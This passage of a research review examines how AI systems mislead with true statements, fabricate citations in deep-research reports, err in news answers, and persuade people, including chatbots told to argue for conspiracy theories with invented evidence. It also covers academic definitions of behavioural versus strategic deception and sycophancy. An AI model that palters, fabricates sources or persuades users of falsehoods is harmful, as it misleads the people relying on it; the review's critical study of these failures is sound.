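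But the neutral summary may itself be slanted. If a model gives benefits three times as much space under both instructions, its emphasis shift is zero even though both summaries are one-sided. The neutral summary can also be too pessimistic. In the insurance example, it ended by warning that the plan's costs were "unpredictable", a judgement the model had added, so some of the difference between the two summaries comes from pessimism in the neutral one.

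The formulas also treat all facts as equally important. In one finance scenario, a 60-year-old is choosing a retirement investment. The fund's largest one-year fall, 18%, probably matters more to this client than the number of securities it holds, but omitting either would change the selection score by the same amount. Similarly, if nine good trials find that a drug works and one poor trial finds that it doesn't, a summary that gives each side half the space gets a perfect emphasis score of zero, even though it gives readers the wrong idea of the evidence.

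Peters and Chin-Yee compare each summary with the original text, so their test does not catch a model that repeats a scientist's exaggeration. Models may drop more facts in ordinary use than in JANUS, where six short facts easily fit into a summary. A summary of a 30-page report must leave out most of the report, and the low omission rate in JANUS is weak evidence of which parts a model would keep.

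A more useful question about an omission is whether the missing fact would have changed what a reasonable reader believed or decided. Giannouris and colleagues asked their two human judges, who could see all six facts, a version of this question. Answering it requires judgement, but it distinguishes omitting a car's colour from omitting that the car failed to start.

### Whether intent matters

A person who palters knows that the listener will draw a false conclusion. It is much harder to show that a language model has anything like this knowledge, and researchers disagree about whether they need to.

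In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define deception as output that systematically creates or maintains false beliefs in the people who receive it, regardless of intent. They classify deception by how the output arose. Behavioural deception is a side effect of training, as when a model invents a citation because its training rewarded text that looks like one. Calling deception strategic requires evidence that the system has an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and chooses its output for that reason.

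A model might falsely say that a supplement has strong clinical evidence. It might do so because it lacks accurate information, because training rewarded agreement with users, or because it has an objective that the user's false belief would serve. The statement alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

JANUS changes the incentive and measures the effect on the text. The results show that models respond to an institution's aim, but not that a model represented the reader's false belief as a means to that aim, since imitating sales writing would produce the same pattern. Chandra and colleagues' simulated chatbot clearly has no goal of convincing anyone of a falsehood. It only supports whatever the user has just said, yet some users become certain of something untrue.

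Liang and colleagues are more willing to speak of intent. They infer a model's "effective intent" from the outcomes it favours and its "effective belief" from the probability it gives to a statement. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between that probability and whether the model asserts the statement. An index near 1 means that the model's claims have little to do with what it represents as true. Preference training in the shop raised the index by 0.285. But the index can't identify paltering, because a palterer asserts only true things. A model that mentioned the fund's strong returns and never its risks could have an index close to zero.

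A slanted summary misinforms its reader equally whether or not the slant is deliberate, so intent shouldn't decide whether an evaluator counts the error. For the same reason, "paltering" in a study of models should be read as describing the text and its effect, unless there is separate evidence of a strategy.

Intent matters more when developers choose a remedy. Shi and colleagues expect better training signals to reduce behavioural deception, whereas strategic deception would require limits on what the system pursues and tests that it can't recognise as tests. Few benchmarks measure either kind when the statements are true. Of the 50 benchmarks they surveyed, all tested for fabrication, nine tested for omission, and only three touched on true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis. JANUS, which came later, is one of the first to focus mainly on such statements.

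## Errors in cited research reports and news answers

A report that draws on dozens of web pages is much harder to check than a summary of six facts. Research agents, such as the "deep research" modes of ChatGPT and Gemini, search the web many times for a single question and write a long report with links to their sources. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, counted an average of 41 links per question from OpenAI's agent and 113 from Google's, more than most readers will open.

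### From question to report

Most research agents divide the work among several programs, each run by a language model. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, describe the steps in three leading open-source systems:

1. A planner turns the question into an outline. In some systems the orchestrator, the program in charge of the whole job, does this itself.
2. Searchers look for web pages and condense them into extracts or short summaries.
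3. Researchers write notes from this material and cite a source for each point.
4. The orchestrator combines the notes into a report and attaches the citations.

A fact can lose part of its meaning at any of these steps. Suppose a web page contains the sentence "The county estimated in 1932 that the bridge carried 900 vehicles a day in summer." A searcher extracts "the bridge carried 900 vehicles a day in summer", which drops the date and who made the estimate. A researcher shortens this to "traffic: 900 vehicles a day", which drops the season. The orchestrator writes, "The bridge carries 900 vehicles a day", and cites the page. The link works and the page contains the number, but the reader mistakes an old summer estimate for a current fact.

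The plan matters too, because an agent may never search for something the plan leaves out. One of the three systems, MS-Agent, writes its plan before searching for anything.

### Four ways a cited report can fail

The table uses the invented bridge, which opened in 1931, two months after a flood killed two quarry workers nearby.

| Failure | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing page | The report links to a history of the bridge that doesn't exist. | Open the link. |
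| Unsupported claim | The report says the bridge opened in 1935, but the cited page says 1931. | Compare the claim with the page. |
| False source | The cited page says 1935, and the report repeats it. | Compare the page with better evidence. |
| Misleading combination | Every page is correct and supports its claim, but readers conclude that two men died building the bridge. | Ask what a reader would conclude from the whole passage. |

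Lawyers have particular reason to distinguish invented sources from real ones that don't support the claim. Rao and colleagues note that in 2023 a court sanctioned a New York lawyer whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. A brief can also cite a real judgment for a rule that the judgment doesn't contain. Researchers who test legal research tools call an answer with this error misgrounded rather than false, because the rule itself may be correct.

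### Missing pages

Rao and colleagues measured how often links fail by testing the ones that ten models and agents, mostly from 2025, gave in answer to research questions. They looked up every dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had no record of the page, they classed the link as hallucinated, meaning that the page had probably never existed.

Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of links were dead, and 3.0% to 13.3% had no archive record and were counted as hallucinated. Google's research agent had the highest rate on both measures. For OpenAI's, 10.1% of links were dead but only 3.5% had no record, so most of its dead links probably led to pages that once existed. Some links counted as hallucinated may also have led to real pages that the archive never saved. In a separate test across 32 academic fields, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on healthcare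 and medicine were dead, compared with 4.0% on mathematics.

Missing pages are the easiest of the four failures to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links, GPT-5.1's share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%, and the other two models also finished below 1%. The tool couldn't classify another 10–20% of the links, but a check of 600 of these suggested most led to real pages that block automated visitors. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged.

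### Pages that don't support the claim

A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't contain the cited fact. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports with citations on 130 research questions. A program paired each sentence with its citation, opened the page and recorded whether the link worked. A model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts.

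The table gives the percentage of citations that passed each check for six of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

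A reader who clicks a few links and finds relevant pages will probably trust the report too much. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both had less support for their claims than the versions they replaced.

Onweller and colleagues call the last column factual accuracy, but it measures faithfulness to the cited page. If a paragraph has one citation at the end, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, and the judge counts unclear cases as failures. Some failures may therefore reflect how the program assigned citations rather than errors by the model.

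Citations were supported less often when models could search more. Onweller and colleagues varied how many tool calls, mainly searches, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Opus 4.6, an average drop of 42 percentage points. At every limit, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were on topic. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages.

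That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The test covered only two models, and the paper doesn't report the number of citations checked at each limit. The two starting percentages could come from as few as 14 and 5 citations. An agent that searches more may also write a longer and more detailed report, with more specific claims to get wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't show that extra searching makes a model worse at supporting the same claim.

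### Where the errors enter

Hirsch and colleagues traced errors to particular steps by comparing each sentence with the material given to the program that wrote it. They called a sentence a hallucination if that material didn't fully support it. They used other labels for citation mistakes, such as dropping a citation or relying on an uncited note. They ran each system on 20 questions and sampled up to 10 sentences per step for each question.

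The table gives the percentage of sampled items with a mistake. A dash means that the study has no figure for that step.

| Step | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts copied from a page | 3.8 | 6.4 | – |
| Summaries of search results | 62.0 | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Research notes | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Chapter drafts | – | 61.6 | – |
| Orchestrator's text | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

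Steps that handled one page at a time made the fewest mistakes. MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit summarise each search result separately, while AI-Q's search service summarises several together and had a far higher error rate. This suggests that models introduce many errors when they combine pages, although the systems also use different models. More than half of the sampled sentences in AI-Q's research notes were hallucinations by the study's definition.

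Only the figures for copied extracts in the table directly measure lost context. An extract fails only if cutting it out of the page changed its meaning or made it impossible to interpret. About seven extracts from each system failed, too few for a reliable rate.

In the finished reports, citations supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed them in AI-Q, 28.5% in MS-Agent and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model. Hirsch and colleagues attributed 84.7% of AI-Q's remaining errors to the orchestrator. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and most of the others were citation mistakes. For example, one orchestrator paraphrased a note about Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter and dropped the citation.

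The orchestrator's large share of errors is partly due to how the errors were traced. The tracing works backward from the finished report and stops at the first faulty step. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the figure's citation, the tracing attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The model judge also agreed with human annotators on only 76% of 50 sentences.

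Misattributed claims can be hard to notice. A researcher program in AI-Q wrote that the accounting firm PwC was investing $1 billion in AI, or roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income. The cited press release gives the $1 billion but not the percentage, which came from other documents. A reader who opens the press release will find the $1 billion and may assume that it also gives the percentage.

Hirsch and colleagues found that two simple changes to AI-Q seemed to help. One gave the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the research notes, and the other told it not to use uncited information. Each change raised the share of supported sentences from about 65% to 70% on 50 questions. The standard errors were about four percentage points, so part of the gain could be chance.

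### Sources that disagree

When sources conflict, a report can mislead even if every sentence is supported. It can cite one estimate correctly and leave out another that contradicts it, so the reader thinks the matter is settled. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, name consistency across sources as one of three goals for a good report. They don't calculate a score for it, but use GPT-5 to read the records of two research agents on 100 tasks each and label the agents' errors.

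GPT-5 labeled errors in reports by Open Deep Research, which also ran on GPT-5, and Step Deep Research, which ran on Step-3.5-Flash. It marked 10 Open Deep Research reports and 23 Step Deep Research reports with a label that covers both overlooking a conflict and relying too heavily on one source. Content with little basis in the retrieved sources was more common, with 25 and 80 reports respectively.

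One task was to find evidence on whether an airport with 500,000 passengers a year can have a measurable effect on its region. A search result put direct spending linked to Rapid City Regional Airport at $295 million in 2023. The report gave $153 million and didn't mention the $295 million figure. It also quoted two rates for jobs per departing seat, 0.0114 and 0.005, and then estimated 1,560 jobs from 500,000 seats, although those rates would give 5,700 and 2,500.

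A neglected conflict is more like a misleading combination than a dead link is, but these counts don't separate misleading combinations from other errors. The airport report also gave precise figures from documents the agent never managed to open. Only 3 of the 200 reports had a neglected conflict or over-reliance on one source as the only error GPT-5 found, and even those three may contain unsupported claims that GPT-5 missed.

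### Claim-level audit trails

One response to these problems is to make agents record how they reached each claim. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) propose a graph that links retrieved sources, reasoning steps and final claims, with each link labelled, for example, "supports", "contradicts" or "refines". A reader could follow the links from any claim back to the passages behind it.

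They propose four measures:

- **Coverage:** claims with a complete path back to a source ÷ all claims.
- **Soundness:** citations whose source entails the claim ÷ all citations.
- **Contradiction transparency:** conflicts between sources that the report mentions ÷ all conflicts between its sources.
- **Audit effort:** the average number of minutes an expert needs to check a claim.

Such a record would help reveal several of the errors above. Low soundness would point to the citation for PwC's percentage. If the Rapid City report's sources conflicted on one point and the report didn't mention the conflict, its contradiction transparency would be zero (0/1). Coverage would show that the statement from the Berkshire letter had no citation.

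It would not catch the misleading bridge summary: "The bridge opened in 1931. Two workers were killed. Its engineer resigned." Suppose an agent cites the invented source for each sentence. All three claims have a path to the source, which entails them, so coverage and soundness are both 3/3. With only one source, there are no conflicts to report, so contradiction transparency is undefined (0/0). An expert could check each claim in seconds. The summary gets the best possible result, but readers still think that two workers died building the bridge.

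The graph could make some omissions easier to find. It includes every source the agent retrieved, so a reviewer could check the ones that no claim uses for important evidence. That wouldn't help with the bridge example, because the flood and the deaths are in the same source. The graph's excerpt from that source might also leave out the flood. The recorded reasoning would help only if the agent had written down the false connection, and an agent can write three separate sentences without doing so.

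An evaluator could add readers' likely conclusions to the list of claims, as with the unified definition of hallucination. "Two workers died building the bridge" would become a fourth claim with no support, and coverage would fall to 3/4. But none of the four measures helps predict those conclusions.

### Errors in news answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest studies of how deployed products answer questions about the news. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, published it with the BBC. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They rated 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45% of them.

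| Type of problem | Answers with a significant problem | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% | Claims that the cited source doesn't support, missing sources, and false or uncheckable statements about sources |
| Accuracy | 20% | Wrong facts and altered quotations |
| Context | 14% | Too little information, or too few perspectives, for a non-expert to understand the answer |

A single answer could have several of these problems. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical radio segment as fact. It linked to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the cited information and changed the wording of a quotation. The reviewer complained that the answer had "zero context".

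Context is the category closest to misleading combinations, because the journalists were judging whether an answer was complete and not misleading. The figures for sourcing and accuracy measure ordinary errors. Some or all of the 14% of answers with a significant context problem may also have had a significant accuracy problem, so the share with the first but not the second could be anywhere from zero to 14%.

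Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other three assistants were all below 25%, so the overall figure depends heavily on Gemini. The journalists also asked the assistants to use material from the journalists' own organisations where possible, which most users wouldn't do. The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier, and the share of the answers it checked that had a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds.

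All four products have changed a lot since then, but people still cite the 2025 figures. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) repeated them in July, along with a survey finding that 10% of respondents used chatbots for news.

Newer tests mostly measure whether individual facts are right. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports at least one verifiable factual error, such as a wrong date or number, in about 30% of answers. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard of false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The two sets of results don't conflict, because a chatbot can reject a well-known falsehood and still get a date wrong.

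Practical advice can also be wrong because it leaves out conditions. Which?, a British consumer organisation, found that an answer from ChatGPT listed travel insurance as mandatory for visits to countries in Europe's Schengen area. The law requires it only for people travelling on a visa, which UK residents don't need. An answer from Copilot wrongly described passengers as always entitled to a full refund if their flight is cancelled or delayed. Both answers turned a conditional rule into a false general one, so an ordinary fact-check should catch them.

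For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But several models gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. If a chatbot describes an English rule correctly and cites the right government page, a checker that compares the answer with that page may find nothing wrong, even though a reader in Scotland may follow a rule that doesn't apply there.

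## Whether readers notice

An error does less harm if the reader notices it. Readers who know the subject may notice it at once, but others have to check. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 examined what readers trust and whether they check, but mostly for false claims rather than true ones that mislead in combination.

### Fluent wording

In a study by communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands, users rated a fluent chatbot that gave wrong answers as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

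The users may have missed the mistakes, but the result doesn't prove it. If fluency and correctness each add a fixed number of points to a rating, equal ratings for the fluent, wrong chatbot and the curt, correct one mean that both add the same number. The users could have noticed every mistake and marked the chatbot down, then marked it up by the same amount for its style. It may also be that neither style nor correctness affected the ratings. Comparing correct and wrong answers in the same style would settle the matter, but the university's summary doesn't give that comparison, the number of participants or the size of any effect.

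A conversational style also makes false health advice more convincing. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each person sent it a question from a prepared list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. People found the information more credible when the replies were more conversational. All the answers were false, so the experiment doesn't show how well people could tell false answers from true ones.

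Warmth had a similar effect in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026). People agreed with a chatbot's wrong answers more often when it was warm. They had fact-checking tools, which some always used and others never used.

### Links, warnings and checking

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults text from Google's AI search summaries on subjects such as gun control and vaccines, and asked them to rate its accuracy, completeness and other qualities. Adding links raised participants' trust in the text, and invented or broken links raised it as much as valid ones did.

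Li and Aral also tested highlighting to show the model's confidence. One version marked low-confidence passages in orange, and the other also marked high-confidence passages in green. People trusted highlighted answers less, and Li and Aral conclude that this happens whether the model's confidence is high or low. But both versions included orange passages, so the experiment can't show that green highlighting alone would lower trust.

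Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, gave people answers with zero, one or five citations and recorded who checked them. Citations raised trust even when they were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, perhaps because they found some were irrelevant. But people who already doubted an answer may also have been more likely to check its citations.

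Liao and Sundar's experiment depends less on who chose to check, because one group had to click a button that showed whether evidence supported the answer. A second group could choose whether to click it, and nearly half did. A third group saw only a small icon warning of possible mistakes, and a fourth saw neither the button nor the icon. According to McVerry, trust fell only among people who clicked, so the icon alone did not lower it.

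Labels showing a model's confidence or sources may matter most when readers never find out whether the answer was right. *When Should I Trust This?* (Augenstein, 2026) reports an experiment with 5,151 people on answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. The labels changed people's first impressions, but the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. Chatbot users seldom find this out, so they may act on a first impression.

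### Chatbots that argue for conspiracy theories

Trust ratings don't show whether people end up believing something false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured belief directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Across four studies, 3,996 US adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, and the participants rated their belief again. In Studies 1, 2 and 4, the researchers allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. In Study 3, they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

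A language model with web access scored the accuracy of each checkable claim from 0 to 100, and Costello and colleagues counted a claim as false if it scored below 40. The table covers the conversations in which the researchers had told the chatbot to argue for the theory.

| Chatbot | False claims | Average change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards (Study 1) | 26.5% | +13.6 |
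| Standard GPT-4o (Study 2) | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate (Study 3) | 5.9% | +4.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Study 4) | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Study 4) | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 (Study 4) | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| GPT-5.2 (Study 4) | 3.6% | −14.0 |

In Study 4, GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. Of the other three models, Claude made the lowest share of false claims and changed people's beliefs the most. The models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that persuasion doesn't depend on false claims. Developers have since released newer versions of all four models.

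Participants showed little sign of noticing that the chatbot was misleading them. In Study 1, they rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5 on average when it argued for the theory and 3.84 when it argued against, and they found it about equally unbiased in both cases. Costello and colleagues also pooled conversations from all four studies, keeping only those in which the chatbot had followed its instructions. In the pooled data, people rated it slightly higher when it argued against the theory, but this difference did not depend detectably on how many of its claims were false.

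People were more cautious about what they would publish. In Study 4, the share who said they would post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after a chatbot argued against it. When Claude argued for it, that share rose by only 8.8 points, which could be due to chance.

### True claims and a false conclusion

Costello and colleagues distinguish local truth (whether each claim in an argument is true) from global truth (whether its conclusion is true). One participant was unsure whether the government controlled people's behaviour with chemtrails, chemicals that aircraft supposedly release. After standard GPT-4o presented invented evidence, the participant's belief rose from 49 to 99. Suppose it had instead said that aircraft leave long white trails, that governments have paid for cloud seeding, and that the US Army secretly sprayed a chemical over American cities in the 1950s.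 All three claims are true, but the conclusion is false. A claim-by-claim score such as FActScore measures only local truth.

From Study 3, Costello and colleagues infer that GPT-4o could still mislead people with mostly true claims, a form of paltering. The averages alone are not enough to establish this. If false claims did all the persuading and each had the same effect, the increase in belief should have fallen to

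11.9 × (5.9 ÷ 22.8) ≈ 3.1 points.

The actual increase was 4.55 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.5 to 6.6, which includes 3.1. An average conversation had about 12 checkable claims, of which roughly 0.7 were still false. One vivid made-up claim could be enough to persuade someone. Some of the other claims may also have been doubtful, because a claim that scored 45 did not count as false.

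The evidence is stronger in conversations where GPT-4o followed its instructions. In 14.8% of the Study 3 conversations where it was supposed to argue for the theory, it did not, often because the accurate facts led it to argue the other way. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the chatbot had 64% of the effect it had in Study 2, or between 7 and 8 points, which is well above 3.1. By these figures, the conversations where it didn't argue for the theory explain a little less than half of the drop in effect between the two studies, although Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to them. The remaining conversations may have been about theories with more suggestive facts, which would make true claims look more persuasive than they usually are.

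Even in the quarter of Study 3 conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 5.12 points. In the corresponding quarter of Study 2, it rose by 11.5 points, almost as much as in that study as a whole. These groups had only 94 and 97 conversations, and Costello and colleagues chose the comparison after seeing the data. A conversation with a high average accuracy score could also still include an occasional false claim.

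Studies 2 and 3 used separate samples, so participants were not randomly assigned to the chatbot with the accuracy instruction. Participants in Study 3 were younger, with an average age of 48 compared with 59. Costello and colleagues did not preregister the study and label all its results exploratory. Age probably doesn't explain the difference in results, because it had no reliable link with how much people's beliefs changed across the four studies. Arguing against the theories also lowered belief by similar amounts, 12.9 points in Study 2 and 11.0 in Study 3. The accuracy instruction therefore very probably made the chatbot less able to promote conspiracy theories. True claims probably accounted for much of the remaining persuasion, though this is less certain.

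### Corrections

After a chatbot had argued for their theory, participants read that the AI might have used false or invented information. They then talked to a new GPT-4o chatbot instructed to rebut each false claim from the first conversation. After this correction, belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points in Study 1 and 15.4 in Study 2, ending 5.8 and 3.2 points below where it had started. Corrections also reversed the first chatbot's effect in Study 4.

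Participants gave their final ratings immediately, so these results don't show how long the corrections last. Part of the effect may also come from the notice itself, which told people that the chatbot had probably misled them.

Rebutting false claims may work less well when nearly all the claims are true. Study 3 participants received the same correction, so their results would be the most informative on this point, but the paper's main text doesn't report them.

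### Why a misleading combination may be harder to catch

A reader who looks up the three sentences of the bridge summary will confirm all of them. None of them states that two men died building the bridge, so the check won't expose that false belief. A button like Liao and Sundar's would probably show that evidence supports the answer, and the reader might then trust the summary more.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a reader thinks a three-sentence summary has a 60% chance of being sound, a 30% chance of containing false claims and a 10% chance of misleading with true ones. Each sentence passes a check half the time if the summary contains false claims, and always passes otherwise.

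If all three sentences pass, the chance that the summary contains false claims falls from 30% to 5%, and the chance that it is sound rises from 60% to 81%. But the chance that it misleads with true claims also rises, from 10% to 14%. Checking rightly makes the reader more confident, but it doesn't help them tell a sound summary from one that misleads with true claims.

Reading the source can still help. In the bridge example, the passage that confirms the two deaths also mentions the flood and the quarry, so someone who opens the page may realise what the summary left out. A tick beside the sentence or a short search extract might not reveal the omission. One-sided selection is harder to detect this way, because the missing fact may be on a page the answer doesn't cite.

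Costello and colleagues say paltering "may be especially difficult to detect", but none of the experiments described here, including theirs, tested this. A direct test would give randomly chosen readers the same false impression, either by stating it outright or by implying it with true claims. Both groups could look things up, and the researchers would compare how many people in each noticed the problem. In the closest result so far, Chandra and colleagues' simulated users, once warned about sycophancy, fared worse with a truthful chatbot than with one that could invent facts.
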